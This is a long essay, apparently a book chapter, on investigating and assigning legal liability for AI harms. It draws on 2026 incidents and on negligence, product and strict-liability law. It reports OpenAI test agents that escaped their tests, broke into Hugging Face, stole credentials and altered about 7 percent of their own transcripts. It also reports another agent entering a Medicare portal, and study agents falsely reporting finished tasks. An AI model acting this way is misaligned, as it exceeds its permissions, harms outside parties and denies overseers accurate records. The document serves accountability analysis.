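| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal server | OpenAI takes the server offline, but the leaders in charge of incidents do not realise how much the agents have been communicating |
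| 6–7 July | OpenAI fixes the weakness it has found and restarts the tests | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the server's software |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, and OpenAI does not |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | OpenAI contacts it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data is safe |
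| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' communications and some earlier incidents at a security conference | |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | |

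On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Each company had part of the explanation, and either might have taken much longer to find the rest alone.

The table also shows that a company's leaders can lack knowledge that its employees have. Someone at OpenAI saw agents misusing the server in May and others saw it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage still did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

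For anyone assigning blame, the most important entry is the advice on 27 June not to stop the test. OpenAI deserves some credit for choosing to publish it, which is the only reason we know about it. But we do not know who gave the advice, what they had seen or whether anyone was under pressure to finish the tests. OpenAI (2026) had not mentioned the May and June episodes when it first announced the incident on 21 July. A company still working out what happened may have good reasons to keep its first statement short, but without that information outsiders could not have known what to ask.

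### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. Nobody outside OpenAI noticed. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November at a senator's request. The 22 September date and the date of the warning to the signals agency come from *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that relays reporting by The Guardian. All dates are in Australian time.

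| Date in 2026 | Who knew, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal, and neither OpenAI nor the government notices |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach while reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where members of the public can report security problems |
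| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, reads the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14–15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness and alert the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time |
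| 24 September | By this date, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has made the breach public |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia, and it knew what had happened for the last four weeks of that time. It said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account. That was reasonable, since an early warning can be wrong, but the email it eventually sent had only five paragraphs. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said at the hearing that the company had learned it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

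The government was slow too. It took nine days to get the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office, and 12 days to ask OpenAI a question. The first report went unread for a day and a half, which suggests that making companies report is not enough on its own.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed Australia might never have found the breach without its email. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when Hugging Face had already announced an attack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. It took about a month to tell the Australian government, which suspected nothing. The delay may have other explanations, including that the Medicare breach was far less serious and that the company was still busy with the first incident. But when only one party knows about a harm, it can choose when to disclose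 it and has little to lose by waiting.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. There they worked from about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and some seemed to end early.

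The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI set the period of METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed the seven questions, one of which it added itself. The researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh server, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing nothing critical. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the review concentrated on a single week. The review did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate, so METR could not examine the advice of 27 June.

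METR's researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

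METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need a company's invitation to examine the next accident have a reason to soften their criticism of this one.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, making a recorded action look different from the real one in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR found that it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

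A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigated the Tempe crash. METR also wants more access than it got. It thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

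Still, a narrow investigation was much better than none. Hugging Face's customers learned more in six weeks than sub-postmasters did in ten years. METR corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' goals and persuaded the company to provide more data after finding the first set incomplete.

### When several agents share the work

Harm is harder to trace when agents belonging to different people work together. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own computers, email accounts and memory, and let them exchange messages with people and with one another. Each agent had an owner who set it up. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make things go wrong.

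The agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners, and an outsider could pass as an owner. Unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent, asked to keep something confidential, disabled its own email program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

These failures affect the records that an inquiry would use. If an agent logs a file as deleted when it still exists, the log is misleading, even though nobody meant to deceive. If an outsider pretends to be the owner, the log will show the owner's name instead of the outsider's. The agents in the study could also edit their own memory and instructions, so an inspector who examines an agent a week later may find that both have changed since it acted.

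The study cannot show how common such failures are, because its participants were trying to cause them. The software was also unreliable, and people prompted most of what the agents did. But the study found that such failures can happen in a realistic setting, so an agent's own report is not sufficient evidence.

The same trouble could arise in ordinary business, without an attacker. An opinion article in Observer describes a hypothetical case in which one agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a third dispenses it and a drone delivers the wrong medicine. Each company's log covers only its own system, so none shows what passed between them. The article proposes a shared standard for recording each handover, but notes that these records would also show who was at fault, so no company has much reason to go first. Large customers could insist on it. If the 200 hospitals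 refused to buy a scheduling agent that did not record who gave it each instruction, the developer would probably add that record.

### Duties to report and to listen

Companies voluntarily publish a good deal about their models, but less than they used to. In the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed some questions and added companies between editions, so the fall exaggerates how much any one company reduced its disclosure. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Information about use and effects matters most to someone who has been harmed.

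A high score would not have helped the Medicare officials, who needed to hear about one event. Some laws now require companies to report events. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most capable models to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a statistics portal would probably not count. The law also does not require the company to tell the victim.

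The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that many of them have signed commits them to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It is less clear how far these rules cover tests of unreleased models, where both of the 2026 incidents began. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and Kwon said OpenAI would support it.

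A reporting duty helps only if someone inside the company recognises the incident and passes it on. If managers do not, an employee may be the only source of the information. In 2015, a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, told the BBC that staff could alter branch accounts remotely, and he later gave evidence in the High Court. The California law bars AI developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks when they report certain dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the EU's AI law.

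The Californian protection covers only some employees and some dangers. An on-call OpenAI employee who objected to the advice of 27 June might have had to work out whether the agents' behaviour was a catastrophic risk or merely alarming before she knew whether the law protected her. Contractors, who do much of the testing of AI systems, are in a weaker position.

### Who has to prove it

If one party holds the evidence, a court can change what happens when that party fails to produce it. Judges have long been able to assume the worst about a document that someone has destroyed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, goes further:

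1. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the person shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect, even if the company has cooperated. The same applies to whether the defect caused the harm.
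4. The company can try to disprove either presumption.

Under such rules, Castleton could have asked for Fujitsu's list of faults, and the Post Office could not have won by withholding it. Those rules would have had to come from a different law, since the directive does not cover disputes over debts. Such rules also help developers that keep good records, who can use the records to disprove false claims.

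The California law similarly shifts the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Companies can fairly object that it can be very hard to prove that a complicated system did not cause a harm. A small developer might settle a weak claim because it cannot afford to disprove it. A sensible rule would therefore require some evidence from the claimant first, as the directive does. The woman with the tumour could show that she lost her operation and that an urgent patient should not have lost it. The hospital would then have to explain the ranking.

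If criminal courts returned to the 1984 rule, prosecutors would again have to certify the clock in every telephone, and someone could sign a certificate for Horizon without knowing about its faults. It seems better to give the accused records of the system's known faults and changes, and other users' complaints, whenever the case depends on disputed software. But this will not help much if the prosecution cannot get them either. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that British prosecutors may soon use AI to decide which documents might help the defence, and that the companies behind such tools may treat their design as a trade secret. A defendant could then be denied a document because of a choice that neither side's lawyers can examine.

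### What secrecy protects

Some records should stay private. If OpenAI had described the weakness in JFrog's software before JFrog could repair it, other attackers could have used it. The transcripts of the July attack would help criminals carry out similar attacks. The hospital's logs contain the medical details of 31 people. A developer that spent years on its ranking method could lose customers if competitors copied the method from a court file. Investigators also depend on people speaking freely. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that airlines and pilots will cooperate.

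These reasons justify limiting who sees a record, but not keeping it from everyone. METR's researchers read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices and published their conclusions with only short extracts. Courts often let the opposing side's expert examine a trade secret under an order not to share it. The Houston teachers could not check their scores because a company owned the formula. A similar arrangement would have let them check without giving the formula to a competitor.

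Confidential inspection works only if the party being inspected does not control it. The inspector would need to choose the questions and the period, copy records before anyone can change them, and decide what to publish after hearing objections. A company could still ask to keep a detail secret, but someone else would rule on the request. Which bodies could do this permanently, rather than after an accident, is a separate problem.

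Even when an inspection is well run, the affected person has to trust an expert she has never met. The hospital's patients would learn that an inspector had seen the ranking and found it indefensible, but they would not see every line of it. That may be enough for most of them. The woman with the tumour would want to know at least why the agent chose her, who allowed it to, and when the hospital found out. The hospital could tell her all of that without disclosing other patients' records or any of the developer's code.

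## Who pays when an AI system does harm

If the woman with the tumour gets the hospital's records, she can use them to claim compensation. She would have to decide whom to sue and on what legal ground. Whether the defendant could have prevented the harm matters a great deal on some grounds and very little on others.

### How four kinds of liability treat control

Most people who sue over an accident allege negligence. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, they generally have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury. Control matters because a court can fault defendants only for failing to do something they could have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose the hospital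 spends $50,000 a year to have a doctor check every cancellation, and this removes a 5 percent yearly chance of a $2 million harm. The check prevents $100,000 of harm a year on average, so a hospital that skips it is careless by Hand's test.

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show a defect in the thing sold, which may be a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. The maker pays because it chose the design for everyone. American claimants who attack a design often have to show that the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost, so these cases can resemble negligence cases. The woman might argue that the agent should have been designed not to run without an approval step.

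Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. An employer must compensate people whom an employee carelessly harms at work, even if it trained and supervised her well. To decide who counts as an employee, courts traditionally ask whether the employer had the right to control how she did the work. The law firm Dickinson Wright (2026) explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* that the leading American summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, rather than as an employee, even though an AI agent might seem to pass the control test easily. This prevents companies from avoiding liability by blaming their software. When Air Canada argued in 2024 that its website's chatbot was responsible for its wrong answer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had said.

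This rule can hurt victims too. If a clerk had carelessly cancelled the operation, the hospital would have to pay even if its managers had done nothing wrong. But if the agent cancels it for an equally bad reason, the woman must show that a manager was careless or the software was defective. Some legal scholars would therefore hold deployers liable for AI agents as employers are liable for staff. A court could then ask whether a competent clerk would have done what the agent did.

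Customers who use an AI agent can also lose money. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent someone's money without permission. Nearly every American state has a law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind its user, even if no human reviewed it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The hotel did nothing wrong, so she may have to pay and then argue with the agent's developer.

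Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with explosives is usually strictly liable for the harm it causes, meaning that the victim does not have to prove carelessness. He is liable regardless of how much he controlled the details, because he chose to carry on a dangerous activity and decided how much of it to do. The woman would need a rule like this if the hospital and the developer had both taken every reasonable precaution. A legislature could adopt one without settling whether responsibility gaps exist, because strict liability does not require anyone to deserve blame.

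### Why criminal intent is hard to find

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but this doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI committed a crime. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally entering a computer without authorisation, whereas OpenAI's staff intended to run tests. Nobody can prosecute the agents, and lawyers would struggle to say what the agents intended.

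American courts can convict a company of a crime, but usually because an employee committed it in the course of her work. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have used her emails to prove what she knew. When AI agents break in, each employee may know only that a test is running or that an alert has gone off. Keith reports that lawyers at a congressional panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

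Legislators can deal with this by requiring a less guilty state of mind. A person is reckless if she knows of a serious risk and ignores it, and negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would do three things:

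1. It would extend parts of the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
2. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
3. It would let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit or attempt such offences.

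The words "had reason to know" matter most. With them, a prosecutor would not have to prove that any executive had read the alerts, so a company could not protect its leaders by keeping the alerts from them. But someone could also commit a crime through something close to carelessness, and Murphy has said that company heads could go to prison. That standard is much easier to defend for a fine or a damages award than for a prison sentence.

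Hawley argues that an AI agent is a product. At a hearing reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he complained that executives warn about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility for what they make. President Trump has repeatedly objected that new rules could slow American development. The bill's prospects are unclear. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a business leaders' group calling for AI liability rules. But bills that have not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

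Two lawsuits against OpenAI do not depend on the bill. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails that a third party has approved. OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model.

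### What California changed

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used AI can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far other people were at fault.

If the 200 hospitals were in California, AB 316 would bar the developer from arguing in its defence that the agent chose the patients. The developer could still argue that it had no reason to expect the hospital to remove the approval step, or that the hospital was mostly to blame. The woman would still have to prove negligence or a defect, because AB 316 creates no new duty. The law firm Baker Botts also describes the prohibition as narrow. It helps claimants most when the company has no better defence.

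### The Character.AI case

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play historical or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, started using it shortly after he turned 14 in 2023. He became attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before starting the company and later returned.

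In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a trial. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also held that Garcia, whose complaint included many allegations that the defendants knew of the danger, had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk or take adequate precautions. The duty therefore came from creating a foreseeable risk that the defendants could reduce, which is close to the philosophical idea that the power to prevent harm brings responsibility for it.

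The ruling on Google also matters to other companies that supply technology for AI products. Google said it had supplied no part of the app. The judge agreed that Google would not be liable merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia also alleged, among other things, that Google had contributed intellectual property and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. If those allegations are true, a jury could find that Google had substantially helped to build a defective product.

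Garcia could also pursue Google for aiding Character.AI's wrongdoing, but she would have to prove that Google actually knew about it. She pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of the model that she said the app descended from. The Supreme Court had dismissed a case against Twitter because anyone could use its services, but the judge said Google's help was different. Under this reasoning, a cloud provider that rents identical servers to thousands of customers would probably be safe, but one that adapts its equipment to a single developer might not be.

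The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. A post on Eric Goldman's Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), suggested that the novel technology had "flummoxed" her. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concluded more positively that existing law is flexible enough for AI without new doctrines. That seems premature, since Garcia never had to prove her allegations. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not immediately available. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and other judges do not have to follow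 Conway's ruling.

### The European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which starts to apply in December 2026, makes defects easier to prove and makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defect without proof that it was careless. Several of its rules depend on who controls the product. A manufacturer normally escapes liability for defects that appeared after the sale, but not if they came from a software update that it controlled or from its failure to supply a security update. Someone who substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control becomes its manufacturer in law. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must also consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning. If the developer still controlled the updates, signing the contract would therefore not end its responsibility for the agent's ranking.

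The directive prevents companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. But it covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not help a borrower if a bank's software unfairly refused them a loan. It also applies to the agent's developer rather than to the hospital as a provider of care.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for cases that depend on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI system did, and claimants could have obtained evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission said in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. The borrower must now rely on other rules, such as data protection and discrimination law, and on her own country's negligence law.

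### Dividing the bill

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing each harm back through five layers of human choices. The Brighter Side of News summarises his paper in *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The layers apply to the hospital as follows.

| Layer | The choice | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | The developer rewards quick, cheap rescheduling |
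| Training | Data, design and feedback | Its engineers see the agent favour patients who are easy to rebook, and leave it that way |
| Deployment | Users, permissions and safeguards | The director removes the approval step |
| Instructions | What the user asks for | Nobody asks for anything unusual on the Friday night |
| Ongoing care | Monitoring and repair | Neither organisation checks who is losing operations |

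For each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how responsibility should be divided. He does not expect this to produce exact percentages. The table helps mainly because an investigator who fills in every row is less likely to consider only the director. It also shows that the developer made three of the choices, at least in part.

Hilbert admits that this will often be difficult. Several companies may have shaped a system, the evidence may be inside it, later changes may alter it, and lawsuits take years. When nobody can separate the companies' contributions, he points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one polluter can sometimes have to pay the whole bill. Suppose a court awards the woman $3 million and finds the hospital 50 percent at fault, the developer 30 percent, and a small firm that installed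 the agent 20 percent. The installer is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, she receives $2.4 million. If each owes the whole amount, she receives $3 million, and the hospital and the developer must cover the missing $600,000. This is harsh on them, but unlike her, they chose to work with the installer.

A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center bases its approach to AI accountability on medieval English law on animals. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the group classifies systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A city chatbot that gives bad advice is like a Pomeranian, fairly harmless and with a clear owner. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of people have copied and altered is like a fox, which society mostly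 tolerates. A dangerous agent that answers to nobody is like a wolf, and the group wants rules that keep such agents away from anything important. It also suggests digital "dog tags" that record each agent's owner and permissions.

In the common law, the owner of an ordinarily tame animal became strictly liable for the harm it did once he knew that it was dangerous. This rule would suit AI agents well, because a developer whose agents had already broken out of a test would know that they might escape again. But the comparison with animals works less well for ownerless agents, since wild animals occur in nature, whereas every ownerless agent once had an owner. If owners could end their liability by releasing an agent, they would have a reason to release dangerous ones.

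### Making the machine pay

For agents that nobody can trace to a person, Jordi Weinstock of the Harvard group suggests liability like a corporation's. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up, so an agent could be sued without being conscious or having a vote. Its example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies, which would leave no owner to sue if the agent then harmed someone.

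Under a long-standing rule of maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for a collision, even if its owner is abroad or has hidden behind a chain of companies. Leibo and colleagues think a court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or shut down its software. This could work for an agent with substantial funds, and it would give victims a source of compensation they now lack.

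Critics of the proposal to make AI systems legal persons fear that owners would use them to avoid liability. If a developer registered its scheduling agent as a legal person, gave it $5 million and kept the profits, the victims of $300 million in harm would have only $5 million to share. The history of shipping supports this fear as well as the proposal. An American law of 1851 let shipowners limit their liability to the value of the ship after the accident. When the *Titanic* sank, little of value remained except the lifeboats and some fares, together worth about $92,000. The Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that the owners could invoke the limit, although they later settled for more.

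The danger of giving AI agents legal personhood is that it could replace the owner's liability, but compensating victims of ownerless agents does not require that. A legislature could let victims seize an agent's assets and keep the people who released it liable for the rest. Personhood would then add little in ordinary cases, where an owner exists, because victims can already take the owner's money.

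### Companies that cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). It now estimated its assets and debts at $50 million to $100 million each, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*. Disney made the opening bid, offering $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

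The lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI went bankrupt. The company blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Anyone who sued it now would have to join a queue of creditors. Google, however, can easily afford a judgment. It hired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). The ruling that a supplier could be liable may therefore be worth more to later claimants than the ruling against the app's maker.

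The law professor Steven Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

1. An AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected loss is $1 billion.
2. The firm that runs it is worth $2 billion. It can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million.
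3. A precaution costing $100 million would halve the risk. It would save society $500 million on average.
4. The same precaution would cut the firm's expected liability from $20 million to $10 million. The firm would spend $100 million to save $10 million.

A firm that thinks only about money will skip the precaution, and society will lose $400 million on balance. The result depends on the firm's size, because cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent saves the firm, on average, 0.5 percent of whatever it could lose.

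| Value of the firm | Expected liability | What the precaution saves the firm | Is it worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | It breaks even |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

Even the last row may be too optimistic. A company's stock market value depends on future profits, which can disappear on the day of the disaster. The calculation also leaves out conscience, reputation and the fear of prison, which influence real managers, but it assumes that victims always find out who harmed them and win.

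### What strict liability and insurance change

Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but it does not increase the amount the firm can lose, and it can even weaken the firm's incentive to take precautions. Under a negligence rule that courts apply perfectly, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. The precaution therefore saves the $2 billion firm its whole expected liability of $20 million, compared with half of that under strict liability. Even $20 million is less than the precaution costs. But a firm worth $15 billion would save $150 million under negligence and $75 million under strict liability, so it would take the precaution only under negligence.

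The advantage of negligence depends on how often victims can prove carelessness. If they could prove it only half the time, negligence would save each firm exactly as much as strict liability. If they could prove it less often, strict liability would work better. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about, and to consider whether to run the system at all. For AI, where the developer usually holds the evidence and there is no agreed standard of reasonable care, these seem to be good reasons to prefer strict liability, at least for firms that can pay.

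Compulsory insurance addresses the firm's inability to pay for all the harm. If the firm had to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. Spending $100 million on the precaution would then save $500 million in premiums. If the firm had to buy only $20 billion of cover, it would be indifferent to taking the precaution, and with any less it still would not take it.

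But the insurer has to know whether the firm took the precaution. If it charges every firm the same premium, an insured firm has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Insurers normally set prices from records of past accidents, and there are no records of $100 billion AI disasters. A loss that size would also nearly match a recent year's insured losses from all the world's natural disasters, which have been somewhat over $100 billion. Some American insurers have already sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

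Keith's panel discussed a model from nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. American reactor operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than it covers, all of them contribute. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability to that amount. In the invented example, $16 billion of cover would save the firm $80 million, which is slightly too little. But sharing the cost gives operators a reason to watch one another, and after the Three Mile Island accident they set up an institute that inspects every plant. A pool of AI developers could do the same, although its members would be competitors with secrets to protect.

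Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has suggested that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the much larger harm a company risked. The firm would pay before a disaster, while it still had money. This works only if small accidents share their causes with large ones and the firm can survive the award. None of these arrangements helps with a harm so large that no court is left to award damages or insurer to pay them.

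### One large developer or many small ones

If one rich company controls an AI system, victims know whom to sue, and the company can pay damages and often prevent harm cheaply. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, argued that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The developer of the scheduling agent could correct its ranking once, for perhaps $300,000. Otherwise, 200 hospitals must each spend $50,000 a year on checks, a total of $10 million a year. A legislature that wanted someone to be accountable for what AI does might reasonably prefer a few large developers to thousands of small ones.

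Chains of agents show what happens when control is dispersed. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, imagines that Company X's agent passes a task to Company Y's, which calls Company Z's, and that the harm comes from the way they interact. Each legal rule then has difficulties:

- Component liability assumes that someone chose the parts of a product, but here an agent picked the other agents while it was working.
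- Vicarious liability needs someone who authorised the act, and no person chose this combination.
- Courts can divide fault between several wrongdoers only if they know what each contributed, which the companies' separate logs rarely show.

AB 316 would stop all three companies from blaming the AI, but not from blaming one another. Srinivasan proposes compulsory records at every handover, a verifiable identity for each agent, and rules on who pays. One of her options is to presume that the developer of the agent that started the chain is mainly responsible. That is a good default because this developer can choose which agents its own agent may call and can demand records and insurance from the other companies.

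Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, raise a harder problem. Suppose a student downloads one, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a bank. The student is easy to blame but can't cover the bank's losses. The developer has the money, but it cannot recall the model, and a judge may find that the student's crime was the real cause. Hilbert's framework would examine the student's changes separately, which is fair to the developer but leaves the bank without compensation.

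But large companies can also separate control from liability. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had left Google partly to avoid its safety rules and protect its brand, and had then returned to Google in a deal that left only "a shell of a company". Google and the founders settled, so no court decided whether this was true. If it was, the arrangement would have let Google benefit from a risky product that a small firm had to answer for. Judges can sometimes hold a company's owners liable anyway, but in Florida a claimant must show that the owners completely dominated the company, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and caused the injury by doing so.

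Concentration also means that each mistake affects more hospitals. If ten developers sold different scheduling agents, a flaw in how one agent ranks patients would affect about 20 hospitals instead of 200. A large company can afford to fight a lawsuit for ten years, and governments may hesitate to bankrupt a supplier on which every hospital depends. Even a patient who wins compensation from the company has no say in how its agent ranks her next time.

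On balance, concentration helps victims only when the controlling company also has to pay. A rule can often achieve this without making the industry more concentrated. The EU directive, for example, lets an injured person claim the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage.

### What liability might cost

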